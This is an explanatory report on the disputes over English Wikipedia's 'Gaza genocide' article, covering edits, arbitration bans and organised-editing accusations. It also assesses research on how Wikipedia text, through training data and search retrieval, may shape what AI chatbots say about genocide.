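In 2024, editors who spoke to Jewish Journal objected that the body of the article stated the Gaza health ministry's figures as fact, without attribution, although Hamas runs the ministry. They also found citations to Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency and to The Canary, a left-wing British site, both of which Wikipedia's editors considered generally unreliable on such subjects. The Algemeiner added that the ministry had admitted in April 2024 that its data were incomplete for 11,371 of the recorded deaths. These complaints are fair grounds for attributing a figure or replacing a citation, but they do little to settle the title, which depended on how scholars and the press used the word "genocide".

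Editors can also change a sentence in Wikipedia's own voice with little discussion. In February 2026, one editor added "blockaded" before "Gaza Strip" in the opening sentence of the article on the October 7 attacks. JNS's *First line of Wikipedia Oct. 7 entry* reports that only one other editor objected at the time, and only mildly. More objected in August, and a formal discussion began on 11 September. The editor who opened it argued that the best sources treat the blockade as a defining part of the subject. Another replied that "the word suggests justification". They were arguing over whether mentioning the blockade in the first sentence would lead readers towards a moral judgement, and nobody disputed that it existed.

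### Jimmy Wales's objection and the replies

An editor locked the Gaza article on 28 October 2025 after disputes over it became intense. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) first said that Wales had locked it, and was corrected on 4 November. Wales posted his long statement on 2 November, after the lock.

Wales called the article "a particularly egregious example" of a wider problem. Gizmodo quotes him as writing in his "personal capacity", not on behalf of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia's website. He assumed the editors had acted in good faith, but argued that the claim of genocide was "highly contested" and that a neutral article would begin by reporting that some governments, NGOs and legal bodies had applied the label and others had rejected it.

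His wording would have removed the verdict in Wikipedia's own voice, but it lists governments, NGOs and legal bodies and leaves out scholars, whose work the editors had relied on most. The phrase "described or rejected" also doesn't indicate how many are on each side or how much authority they have. A reader could conclude that the UN commission of inquiry and a foreign ministry allied with Israel had equal standing on the question. An attributed sentence could avoid this by naming the main bodies and what each of them found, and by adding that the International Court of Justice has not ruled.

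Editors had already held two formal discussions about whether the opening sentence should attribute the charge of genocide or state it in Wikipedia's voice. Those who defend using Wikipedia's voice argue that UN bodies and most academic sources agree on genocide, so the article should lead with that view and present dissent as opposition to it. They also argue that a government's denial cannot outweigh the scholarly literature, just as it would not in an article about that government's own past crimes. Wales and other critics answer that Wikipedia should not decide the question itself, because many states and scholars still disagree and the legal case is far from judgment.

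The two sides therefore disagree largely about whose opinion should count. The Middle East scholar Asaf Romirowsky takes the objection further and rejects the academic sources themselves. He told Jewish Journal that the number of academics who call the war genocide reflects the "Palestinization of the academy". If he is right, editors could follow Wikipedia's rules and still produce a biased article. But editors have no neutral way to correct for bias in a whole field, because anyone who dislikes its conclusions can allege it. The editor with moderating experience told critics they would do better to try to change the sources than the article.

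In December 2025, more than 40 organisations objected to the pressure to change the article. In a letter published by CAIR (2025), a Muslim civil rights group in the United States, they argued that Wales was unfit to comment on it, citing his description of himself as "a strong supporter of Israel", his more than ten visits there and a $1 million award from Tel Aviv University. Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) puts what is probably the same award at $900,000 and calls on Wales to leave the Wikimedia Foundation's board. These ties are a good reason for readers to check his argument, but they do not refute it. Whether the genocide charge is seriously contested depends on the sources, and an editor with no connection to Israel could make the same objection.

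In reporting on the appeal, Common Dreams and NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite ‘Gaza genocide’ entry* (2025) both defended the Wikipedia article by noting that it described the legal question as unsettled and mentioned the experts who reject the charge. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims that the article conceals the dispute, but it does not answer Wales's complaint about what the article asserts before those qualifications.

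The sentence in Wikipedia's own voice was still in place in late 2026, and by then the article also mentioned the November judgment against Myanmar. Wales's fame drew attention to the sentence but did not give him control over it. Tech for Palestine reports that he was in another dispute in November 2026, over the article on Zionism.

### Who may edit, and whom the arbitrators banned

Almost anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, but articles about the conflict have stricter rules. Editors need an account at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits, and may undo other people's changes only once a day across the whole subject. These rules keep out people who arrive after a news story or a social media appeal, and concentrate decisions among experienced editors.

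The restriction makes some organised editing less effective. The Times of Israel's *Anti-Zionist group in Toronto announces Wikipedia editing event and training* describes a "Free Palestine Wiki Edit-a-Thon" that an activist group planned to start with a lesson for beginners. The organisers wanted to honour "martyred Palestinian artists" and expose "Canadian Zionist backers of genocide", which conflicts with Wikipedia's rule on neutral writing. But someone who opened an account at the event could not legitimately edit the Gaza article until the account was at least 30 days old and had made at least 500 edits. The greater risk comes from people who already meet these requirements, or who first meet them by editing articles on unrelated subjects.

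The Arbitration Committee, a panel of editors that handles serious conduct disputes, has sanctioned editors on both sides. In early 2024 it banned three editors over a pro-Israel campaign in which one of them had urged others to vote to delete or merge an article that called the war genocide. In December 2024 it banned two pro-Palestinian editors indefinitely and restricted three others for canvassing, which means notifying selected people about a discussion to influence its outcome. In January 2025 it barred eight editors from the subject; observers describe six of them as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israel. It also created a "balanced editing restriction", under which a sanctioned editor may devote no more than a third of their edits to the conflict.

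Critics of Wikipedia cite the larger number of pro-Palestinian editors in the January ruling as evidence that this side has distorted its articles. Tech for Palestine, a network of technology workers and activists, blames the bans on a well-resourced campaign by a pro-Israel editor. The ruling concerned editors' behaviour, and editors can add accurate or misleading text whether or not they follow the rules, so the bans are a poor guide to which articles are wrong.

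### Charges of organised editing

The most detailed accusations against pro-Palestinian editors come from the ADL. In *Editing for Hate* (March 2025), the ADL accused about 30 "bad-faith editors" of working together over several years to add criticism of Israel and remove coverage of Palestinian violence.

According to KVIA, those editors had changed some 10,000 articles and were far more active than the comparison groups, one of which edited pages on US-China relations. Jewish Insider (2025) adds that they used "Zionist" as a slur against opponents and edited unrelated pages to avoid detection. High activity alone is weak evidence of collusion, because people who care about the same subject often edit the same pages. The charge of avoiding detection would be more serious if ADL can show that the editors made the unrelated edits for that purpose.

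The historian Shira Klein, whose work ADL cites, objected that ADL had given no evidence of editors repeatedly misrepresenting peer-reviewed research. Tech for Palestine's *Israel is Attacking Wikipedia (to manipulate AI)* (2026) quotes her and also claims that none of ADL's accusations survived scrutiny. Klein's objection is more useful because it implies that ADL's case could be proved by showing an edit beside the source it distorts.

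ADL tried to show lasting damage in a second report, *Damage Done*, in October 2026. Ynet's *טבח ה-7 באוקטובר, חמאס ומשפחת ביבס* reports that researchers traced 382 edits by one banned editor, Iskandar323, and found that 346 of them, or 91%, were still in place in August. They checked six articles, on Israel, Hamas, Zionism, Jews, the Gaza war and the October 7 attacks, but not "Gaza genocide". Ynet points out that an edit that survived is not necessarily wrong. The 91% figure would be more informative if compared with the survival rate of edits by experienced editors who were never banned.

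Israel National News' *ADL: Wikipedia fails to fix distortions on Israel, Hamas, and Oct. 7* reports a 95% fall in coordinated activity after the first report. Ynet specifies that shared conversations on discussion pages fell by about 95%, while the group's total edits fell by only 27%. ADL also found that 11 newly identified accounts had made the latest edit to 144 of 229 articles, and treated this as control of the current text. But the latest edit to an article may change only a comma.

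The report's strongest material concerns particular passages. In November 2023, Iskandar323 removed about 17,000 characters from the article on the Gaza war, including evidence of sexual violence during the Hamas attack. On another page, one account kept restoring the word "reportedly" to a sentence about that violence for 15 months, although at least four editors tried to remove it. A UN team had found reasonable grounds in March 2024 to believe that rape and other sexual violence had occurred at several sites. Wikipedia hedges that finding but states the genocide charge as fact, partly on the authority of other UN investigators. This treatment of sources is inconsistent, but it does not show that the same people arranged both sentences.

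The ADL is also a party to this dispute. In 2024, Wikipedia's editors restricted the use of the ADL as a source on Israel and the Palestinians, partly because of complaints that it conflated criticism of Israel with antisemitism. More than 40 Jewish organisations wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation that June to urge reform.

Tech for Palestine also has a stake. Press reports in September 2024 described members coordinating edits on Discord, a chat service, and quoted one of the group's resources, which called Wikipedia "a battleground for narratives". Investigators attributed 260 edits on 114 articles to the group. Tech for Palestine replies that this is a tiny number over eight months and that none of the edits were to the core articles on the conflict. This is a good answer to the claim that the group reshaped Wikipedia's coverage, but it doesn't address the coordination.

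In its November 2026 report, Tech for Palestine counts 17 pro-Israel efforts to influence Wikipedia over about twenty years, nine of them still active. The best-known case dates from 2008, when a pro-Palestinian site published leaked emails from CAMERA, an American group that monitors coverage of Israel. The emails appeared to advise recruits to feign interest in other subjects until they became administrators, and at least five editors were banned for life. Other efforts were open, including an editing course that two Israeli groups ran in 2010. Naftali Bennett, who led one of the groups and later became prime minister, said, "We just want to show the other side."

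Listing secret recruitment beside a public course makes the campaign look more unified than the evidence shows. The report's title also blames Israel for work that in many cases private groups did. Tech for Palestine itself thinks the efforts had limited effect because Wikipedia's controls are strong.

None of this establishes that organised editing produced the title "Gaza genocide", though a few coordinated participants could have changed the margin of 31 to 27. Anyone can test this by recounting the 2024 discussion without the editors whom the arbitrators later sanctioned and checking whether the remaining arguments still support Roe's decision. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write, answered an earlier report alleging bias against Israel by pointing out that Wikipedia logs its edits, discussions and administrative decisions in public.

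However, the logs often don't identify the people behind the accounts. ADL wants the Wikimedia Foundation to privately verify the identities of editors on contentious subjects, which would make it harder for one person to run several accounts. Tech for Palestine warns that some editors have received death threats after opponents exposed their names, so a confidential register could put people at risk if it leaked.

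### English, Hebrew and Arabic Wikipedia

Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own community of editors, who write the articles and choose their titles. The English edition's policy does not require its titles to match those in other editions. A decision to call the English article "Gaza genocide" therefore does not bind editors in Hebrew or Arabic, who also draw on different newspapers and scholars.

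Wikipedia's language editions have differed on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict for years. In December 2017, the English and Hebrew articles on Jerusalem called it Israel's capital, while the Arabic article reported this as an Israeli claim and placed the city in occupied Palestine. In 2021, Hebrew editors changed "occupation" to "rule" in the title of their article on the West Bank. On 23 December 2023, the Arabic edition added the colours of the Palestinian flag to its logo and suspended editing for the day to protest against the war. Supporters considered this an act of solidarity, while some Israeli users thought it breached neutrality.

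Each edition has its critics. Klein compared English and Hebrew coverage of the Gaza war in 2024 and found the distortions in the Hebrew edition, where she saw a struggle between the Israeli right and left. In 2023 the Kohelet Policy Forum, a conservative Israeli think tank, confirmed that an employee had used false accounts to edit Hebrew articles. ADL accuses the Arabic edition of glorifying Hamas. The World Jewish Congress alleged in March 2026 that between a quarter and a half of the citations in related Arabic articles came from sources linked to groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah. Tech for Palestine responds that ADL relied on poor translations and misunderstood the Arabic. Someone who reads Arabic could settle much of that disagreement by checking the disputed passages.

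Because of these differences, the English article alone cannot show whether a chatbot's answers in other languages match Wikipedia. If a model gives one verdict in English and another in Hebrew, an investigator needs the title and opening sentence from both editions, with the date of each version.

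## Testing what a model absorbed from Wikipedia in training

To find out what a model learned in training, an investigator can turn search off and ask the same questions again. The model then has to rely on the associations left by its training data. If ChatGPT calls the war in Gaza genocide with search on but takes no position with search off, the pages it fetched probably caused the difference. If it gives the same verdict either way, it did not need those pages to reach that verdict.

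The test fails if the chatbot can still look things up. Some apps search unprompted, so it is safer to use an API with no search tool attached. A question about a recent event can check whether the model still has access to outside information. If a model whose training ended before November 2026 can describe that month's judgment against Myanmar, it is using information from outside its training. The investigator should also turn off any feature that carries over earlier chats, and ask each question equally often with search on and off.

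The end date of a model's training data shows which versions of the Wikipedia article it could have absorbed. European Union law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which usually include dates. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives a cut-off of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, after the rename but before the UN commission of inquiry reported. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists web pages collected up to May 2026, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists pages collected up to July 2026 for Claude Opus 5. The OpenAI and Anthropic models could therefore have trained on the opening sentence that states genocide as fact, though the dates do not prove that either company included that page.

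### How much Wikipedia is in the training data

English Wikipedia is tiny compared with the rest of the web. The best figures come from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes the training data of its OLMo models. *OLMo* (2024) lists 6.2 million Wikipedia documents containing 3.7 billion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). That is roughly 0.12% of the full corpus, which has about three trillion tokens according to *Dolma* (2024).

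Many developers give Wikipedia more weight in training than its size alone would give it, by repeating it or by taking less from other sources. It made up about 3% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, according to *The fight over AI training data is coming to a head* (Daniel, 2026). *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) estimates that older public collections of training data gave it two to five times its natural weight.

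The developers of OLMo 2, released in early 2025, trained the models mostly on web pages, then more briefly on selected text, in a stage called mid-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes three versions of the selected text, with 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks made up 7.1%, 3.6% and 4.9% of them, respectively. In the largest version, the developers repeated every article four times. The 7.1% share is nearly 60 times Wikipedia's share of Dolma, but Wikipedia's share of OLMo 2's training as a whole was much smaller.

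Recent research models differ a great deal in how much weight they give Wikipedia in training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) used a mixture that was 6.0% Wikipedia and 7.4% Wikiref, a source apparently made up of web pages that Wikipedia articles cite. *OPEN-1B* (2026) has no separate Wikipedia source and used no document twice, so Brazilek and colleagues are wrong that every known mixture gives Wikipedia extra weight. However, about 80% of OPEN-1B's data comes from web pages, which may include some Wikipedia pages or copies of them.

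Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can calculate such a share for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. OpenAI names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and mentions "reference materials", but does not name Wikipedia. Anthropic also names Common Crawl and mentions "predominantly text-based reference sites". Google mentions publicly available web documents but names no dataset or website. Since all three companies train on vast numbers of public web pages, they have very probably trained on Wikipedia, but how often they repeat it in training is unknown.

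The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin reviews these summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. By December 2026, AIAL had found 80 summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Apertus, an open Swiss model, an A+. An investigator trying to trace an answer to particular documents will get much further with an open model than with the chatbots most people use.

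Wikipedia's share of the training data, even if large, is also weak evidence of how much one article influenced a model. "Gaza genocide" is one of millions of entries, and its influence depends partly on how many other sites repeat its wording.

### How data attribution works

Data attribution estimates how much each training document affected what a model produces. It relies on the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a piece of text. A model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow, its loss on that text is low. The method has four steps:

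1. Choose a test text *q*, such as a question with a particular answer, and measure the model's loss on it, *L*(*q*).
2. Estimate what the loss would have been if the model had never trained on document *d*. Call this *L*₋d(*q*).
3. Subtract the first number from the second. The influence of the document is *L*₋d(*q*) − *L*(*q*). If the result is positive, the document helped the model predict the text.
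4. Do the same for the other documents and rank them by influence.

The second step is the hard one, because retraining a large model without the document, once for every document, would take far too much computation. Researchers therefore use gradients to estimate what retraining would show. The gradient of a text shows how small changes to the model's internal numbers would raise or lower its loss on that text. If similar changes would lower the loss on both a document and a question, then training on the document probably also made the question easier to predict.

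Brazilek and colleagues used two such methods. TrackStar ranks documents by how similar their gradients are to the gradient of a question. MAGIC records every training step and works backwards through the record to estimate how the final loss would have changed without each document. MAGIC comes closer to measuring cause and effect, but it needs access to the whole training process, which companies don't give for commercial models.

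An investigator applying this method to genocide would need to choose the test text carefully. An article about Gaza could make "Israel is committing genocide in Gaza" easier to predict merely because it contains the same words, and it could do the same for "Israel is not committing genocide in Gaza". The investigator would have to measure the article's influence on both sentences, since only the difference between the two would show that the article favours one verdict.

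### What the animal welfare experiment found

Brazilek and colleagues studied a real Wikipedia campaign, though it concerned animal welfare, not genocide. A group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians had made 125 edits to 115 pages, many of them about restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. The edits added sourced material, such as a supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens. Gnauck, one of the authors, belongs to the group, and the others also have an interest in showing that such campaigns work. They disclose their affiliations.

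For the main experiment, the researchers finetuned (trained a little further) Meta's small model Llama 3.2 1B on 118 passages from the group's edits and 118 random passages from other Wikipedia articles. They then used MAGIC to rank all 236 passages by their influence on the model's answers to two sets of questions. One set had 80 questions about animal welfare, such as "What is Restaurant C's chicken welfare policy?" The other had 90 questions about other subjects, such as the number of shops, for the same companies and people.

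The order in which a model reads its training data can affect the results, so the researchers repeated the experiment with five different orders. In all five, the ten most influential passages for the animal welfare questions came from the group's edits. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten did, which is about what chance would produce, since half of all the passages were edits. The average gap in influence between the edits and the random passages was 6 to 30 times larger for the animal welfare questions than for the others. The gap for the other questions was small but statistically significant in four of the five orders, so the claim that the edits had no effect on unrelated questions is slightly too strong.

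The researchers also tested MAGIC's estimates by leaving out groups of passages. In all ten runs, the groups ranked in the same order by predicted effect as by actual effect, although each run had only five groups.

A separate test with TrackStar used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and made a fairer comparison by setting the edits against other sections of the same articles. The result was much weaker. The edits supplied 68% of the top five passages for animal welfare questions and 52% for other questions. TrackStar ranked only the 72 passages in the test, so it could not show whether Wikipedia mattered more than newspapers or company websites.

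The last test measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power *L*, where *L* is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. After finetuning on the edits, the model had a perplexity of 8.4 on animal welfare text. This was 32% lower than the 12.4 of a copy finetuned on the random passages, and about 29% lower than the original model's 11.9.

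This result may show mainly that a model gets better at predicting text it has just read. Brazilek and colleagues describe the animal welfare text as "held-out", meaning that the model had not trained on it. But according to their account of the method, they tested each model on the same two sets of passages that they used for finetuning. The copy finetuned on the random passages improved in much the same way on those passages.

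A bigger problem is that most of the random passages had nothing to do with animal welfare, so the edits had an obvious advantage on questions about it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the group's point of view from that of the subject, because a hostile article about animal welfare campaigners might have ranked just as highly. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need animal welfare text by other writers to test this. A study of the Gaza article would likewise need other texts on the war that reach a different verdict or none.

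They also acknowledge that they measured text prediction, not what a chatbot says in conversation. The questions appear to have had no answers attached, so the scores do not show whether the edits made the model more critical of a restaurant. Even a large influence score for the Gaza article would not show whether the article had moved a model from taking no position to stating genocide as fact.

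Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits already affect the largest models. They calculate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a model trained on 15 trillion tokens than in one trained on about one trillion, because developers repeat Wikipedia in the training data and other sites report the same facts. But they measured the effect after finetuning on 236 passages, half of which were the edits. Those passages would be a tiny fraction of the data in a commercial model's full training, so the calculation probably understates the dilution by a great deal.

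Other sites also make it harder to attribute a model's answer to Wikipedia. If the training data included trade magazines and press releases about a supermarket's broken promise, the model might give the same answer without the Wikipedia edit. This is even more likely with Gaza, which newspapers, courts and academics have written about extensively.

The edits that kept appearing in the top ten contained specific commitments, organisations and dates, while short statements of a politician's position did not consistently rank near the top. An account of what the UN commission found in September 2025 might therefore leave a stronger trace in a model than the label "genocide" in an opening sentence. This is a guess until someone tests it on text about genocide.

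### Text that governments influence

There is stronger evidence that training text can change a model's answers to political questions, but it concerns state media, not Wikipedia. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies. Five are about China, and none measured verdicts on genocide.

In the most informative experiment, researchers continued training Llama 2 13b, a Meta model originally trained on relatively little Chinese text, on Chinese documents. They trained one version on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, another on unscripted state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, and a third on a random selection of Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the first version answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model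 almost 80% of the time. The other two versions also became more favourable, but less so.

In one example, the original model answered a question in Chinese about whether China is an autocracy by confirming that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy, while the one trained on random web pages still called it an autocracy. The researchers matched the two sets of news articles by topic and date, so they could show that the government's wording had an effect beyond the subject matter. The animal welfare experiment had no such comparison.

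Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, but showed no preference on questions about other subjects. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) gives an example from their work. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but in Chinese it answered that this depends on how you define democracy.

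The pattern also appeared across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that each of their studies has other possible explanations. Israel was among the 37, but the comparison leaves out Arabic, one of the conflict's two main languages, because no country has 70% of its speakers.

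*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of state media in large public collections of web text. State media made up 5.3% of Arabic pages, and more than four fifths of those came from outlets the researchers class as state-controlled, including Qatar's Al Jazeera. In Turkish, which matters for questions about the Armenian genocide, the share was 3.4%, mostly from state-controlled outlets. In English it was only 0.19% in 2025.

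The share of state media was highest in Uyghur, at 17.8%. Li and colleagues include Radio Free Asia in that figure, which the United States funds and which has reported extensively on China's repression of the Uyghurs, so the figure doesn't measure the amount of Chinese propaganda. A large share of state media shows that governments could strongly influence answers in a language, but not which government or in which direction.

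These findings make it plausible that text absorbed in training could affect a verdict on genocide, and they are a good reason to test Hebrew, Arabic and English separately. They don't show that a single Wikipedia article could have that effect. Waight and colleagues needed thousands of similarly worded articles to shift a fairly small model. In the Chinese web text they examined, documents sharing long passages with state-coordinated media outnumbered Chinese Wikipedia pages by about 41 to 1. Only 12% of the documents sharing those passages came from known government or news sites, so counting only those sites' pages would have missed most of them. Counting only Wikipedia's own pages would likewise miss copies of its text on other sites.

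### What a search-off test cannot show

If a model with search off answers that Israel is committing genocide in Gaza, it may have learned this from Wikipedia. But its training data also contains news reports, court papers, UN documents and scholarship, including many of the sources that Wikipedia cites. The answer would look the same if the model had learned it from Amnesty International's report and the newspapers that covered it. Comparing models trained before and after the July 2024 rename of the Wikipedia article can help identify Wikipedia's influence, though the other sources also changed in that time.

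Distinctive wording is better evidence of exposure. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media and checked whether they could supply the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. An investigator could do the same with the current opening sentence of the Gaza article. If a model completes it word for word, it has probably seen the sentence, either on Wikipedia or in a news report that quoted it. Failure would prove little, since the models also failed to complete most of the state media phrases. Neither result would show that the sentence changed the model's verdict.

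Wikipedia's wording can also reach a model through text written by another model. OpenAI discloses that it trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text written by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If an older model learned from Wikipedia to associate Gaza with genocide, it could pass the association on in text that never mentions Wikipedia. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* that AI writing tools have in turn affected about 1% of the text in some Wikipedia categories, but they examined subjects such as science, art and sport, which are less politically disputed.

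Later training makes it even harder to tell what a model absorbed from its data, because it can suppress a verdict or turn "likely" into "yes". The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, had this problem when it asked ten models to criticise various governments. Tang reports that the models were more willing to criticise governments that allow criticism than those that punish it. The board could not tell whether this came from the training data or from companies' caution about legal and commercial risks. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes restrictions imposed by companies under government orders from biases inherited from training data, but a user who receives an evasive answer usually cannot tell which is the cause.

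Researchers can study the two stages separately in open models, because some developers release the model from before this later training as well as the finished chatbot. If the earlier version completes a sentence about Gaza with "genocide" and the finished one gives no judgement, the later training has probably changed the answer. The state media experiment suggests that such training doesn't always remove what a model absorbed earlier. Waight and colleagues trained their models on the Chinese documents and then gave them standard English-language training, and the shift in favour of China's government remained.

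## How chatbots with search find, rank and cite pages

Suppose a user turns search on and asks, "Is Israel committing genocide in Gaza?" The system decides whether to search, turns the question into search queries, gets results from an index of web pages, ranks them, chooses passages, writes an answer and attaches links. Wikipedia could gain or lose influence over the verdict at each stage.

Developers have documented only parts of how chatbots find, rank and cite pages. OpenAI offers search as a tool that its models can call, and several companies name their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) and tell publishers how to block them. They reveal much less about how their systems rank pages or choose passages, so researchers mostly infer this from the links in finished answers. The audits in this section cover news, politics, health and everyday facts, but none measured chatbots'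 verdicts on genocide.

### From the question to a ranked list

A chatbot may answer without searching even when search is available. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their websites. Of the 2,848 answers, 252 (8.8%) had no links. Among answers to political questions, 5.7% had none. The answers without links probably came from training alone, though a chatbot can also search and then show no links.

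When a chatbot answers from its training data without searching, it usually cites no source for the reader to check. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked four companies' models about 2,267 Canadian news stories with search off. Of the answers that showed some knowledge of a story from before the model's cut-off, 92% gave no source. If a chatbot answers the Gaza question without searching, readers probably won't be able to see any influence from Wikipedia.

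If the system searches, it first writes the queries, and their wording can affect which pages it finds. "Gaza genocide" exactly matches the title of the Wikipedia article, while "ICJ South Africa Israel latest order" should favour court documents and news reports. This is an inference from how search engines generally work, since no audit covered here compared such queries.

A chatbot can also accept a false assumption in a question even after searching. For example, a user might ask when the International Court of Justice ruled that Israel committed genocide, though no such ruling exists. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put small errors of this kind into questions about American and Canadian news. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented detail 64% of the time.

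The main part of the audit ran from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day the researchers turned new stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, into multiple-choice questions for six chatbots. When asked in Hindi, the chatbots linked to English Wikipedia more often than to any Hindi news site. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi story gave 7%, but one chatbot found an English industry website that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%.

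English Wikipedia was among the three most-linked sites for five of the six BBC services, including the Arabic one. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Stanford HAI's own summary of the study, reports that this was true of all six. Someone who asks about Gaza in Arabic might therefore get an answer based on the English article instead of the Arabic one. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, so the preference for English may be weaker for users in the Middle East.

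The queries go to an index, which contains only pages the search company could collect or license. Wikipedia has an advantage because it is free to read. Court orders and UN reports are also free, but many are long PDFs. Allaham and Diakopoulos could not extract the text of 27% of the pages chatbots linked to, partly because their own software did not handle PDFs. If commercial systems have similar trouble, they will tend to use an encyclopedia's summary of the UN commission's report instead of the report itself. This is a guess, and larger companies may well have solved the problem.

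Google ranks Wikipedia highly for many subjects, but this is a poor guide to what other companies' systems retrieve. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared the 100 sites that each system linked to most. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that it places above some search results, had a 68% overlap with Google's ordinary results, compared with only 25% for an OpenAI model with search. Huang and colleagues also cite another audit in which nearly 30% of the sites linked in AI Overviews did not appear in the ordinary results for the same queries.

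### From passages to sentences

A page affects the answer only through the passages the system uses. A system that used only the first paragraph of the Wikipedia article on Gaza would get the verdict but not Israel's denial, which is in the fourth. Two chatbots could therefore fetch the same article on the same day and give different accounts of it.

Huang and colleagues tested which pages the answers resembled most. They split 1,100 answers from each system into single factual statements, then used software to estimate how well each linked page supported the statements. Wikipedia pages scored 2.6 percentage points above the average linked page for the OpenAI model, 5.4 for AI Overviews and 9.6 for Perplexity. Government pages scored below average for all three.

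This is weaker evidence of Wikipedia's influence than it looks. The same fact may appear on several pages, so a match does not show where the system got it. The scoring also used the best-matching passage on each page, which favours long pages because they have more passages that could match. When the researchers averaged over all passages instead, the disadvantage of short pages almost disappeared. Wikipedia articles are often long, so part of Wikipedia's lead may come from the scoring method.

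Search also seems to change the tone of answers. With search on, the OpenAI model used 40% fewer tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", than the same model without search. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, but by less. Some of this is harmless, because a date the model has looked up needs no hedging. But an answer about genocide might also shorten "a UN commission concluded that Israel committed genocide" to "Israel committed genocide". Huang and colleagues counted words and did not check whether the answers dropped attributions like this one.

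Suzgun and colleagues found that turning search off cut chatbots' accuracy on questions about that day's news from 89–97% to 51–61%. They had three AI models sort the chatbots' 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 71.5% of those answers, the chatbot had failed to find a relevant page or had used a page on the same topic that gave different details. In 1.5%, it had dropped a qualifier such as "proposed", a mistake similar to the common misreading of the International Court of Justice's January 2024 order.

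In another 8.2% of the errors, the chatbot retrieved evidence but answered against it, relying on its own reasoning or what it had already learned. A link beside such an answer shows what the chatbot retrieved, not where the answer came from. These questions each had one correct option, and questions that ask for a judgement probably leave more room for the model's training to influence the answer.

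### Wikipedia's share depends on the question

The highest figures for Wikipedia come from Huang and colleagues, who ran 11,000 queries that people had typed into Google around 2018. The queries were split equally among 11 topics, including history, politics, music and sport. The last column of the table is the third column divided by the second, assuming both are based on all 11,000 queries.

| System | Queries with any link | Queries with a Wikipedia link | Wikipedia's share when there were links |
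|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google results | 99.8% | 81% | 81% |
| OpenAI model with search | 97.0% | 49% | 51% |
| Google AI Overviews | 57.8% | 28% | 48% |
| Perplexity | 74.5% | 58% | 78% |

When Google showed an AI Overview, the Overview linked to Wikipedia about as often as the OpenAI model did. Across all queries, Overviews linked to Wikipedia much less often than the model, mostly because Google showed no Overview for 42% of the queries.

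All of these figures are probably too high for a typical question. The queries came from Natural Questions, a research collection that includes only queries for which Google listed a Wikipedia page among its top five results. The OpenAI model tested was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, used through the API. The 49% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the ChatGPT app cites Wikipedia in late 2026.

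Models linked to Wikipedia much less often in a test of political fact-checking. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave models about 6,100 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had already rated. Two OpenAI models with search linked mostly to fact-checking sites, followed by news and government sites. Wikipedia was one of the ten most-linked sites but received relatively few links.

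This is probably because PolitiFact had a page on every claim. Given only the claim and the name of the person or group who made it, the two models linked to that exact page in 44% and 46% of their answers. Wikipedia rarely has an article on a single claim, such as whether a senator misquoted a budget figure, but it has articles on most of the people, places and wars that users asked Google about. In the test by Huang and colleagues, Wikipedia appeared in 93% of the ordinary results for history queries.

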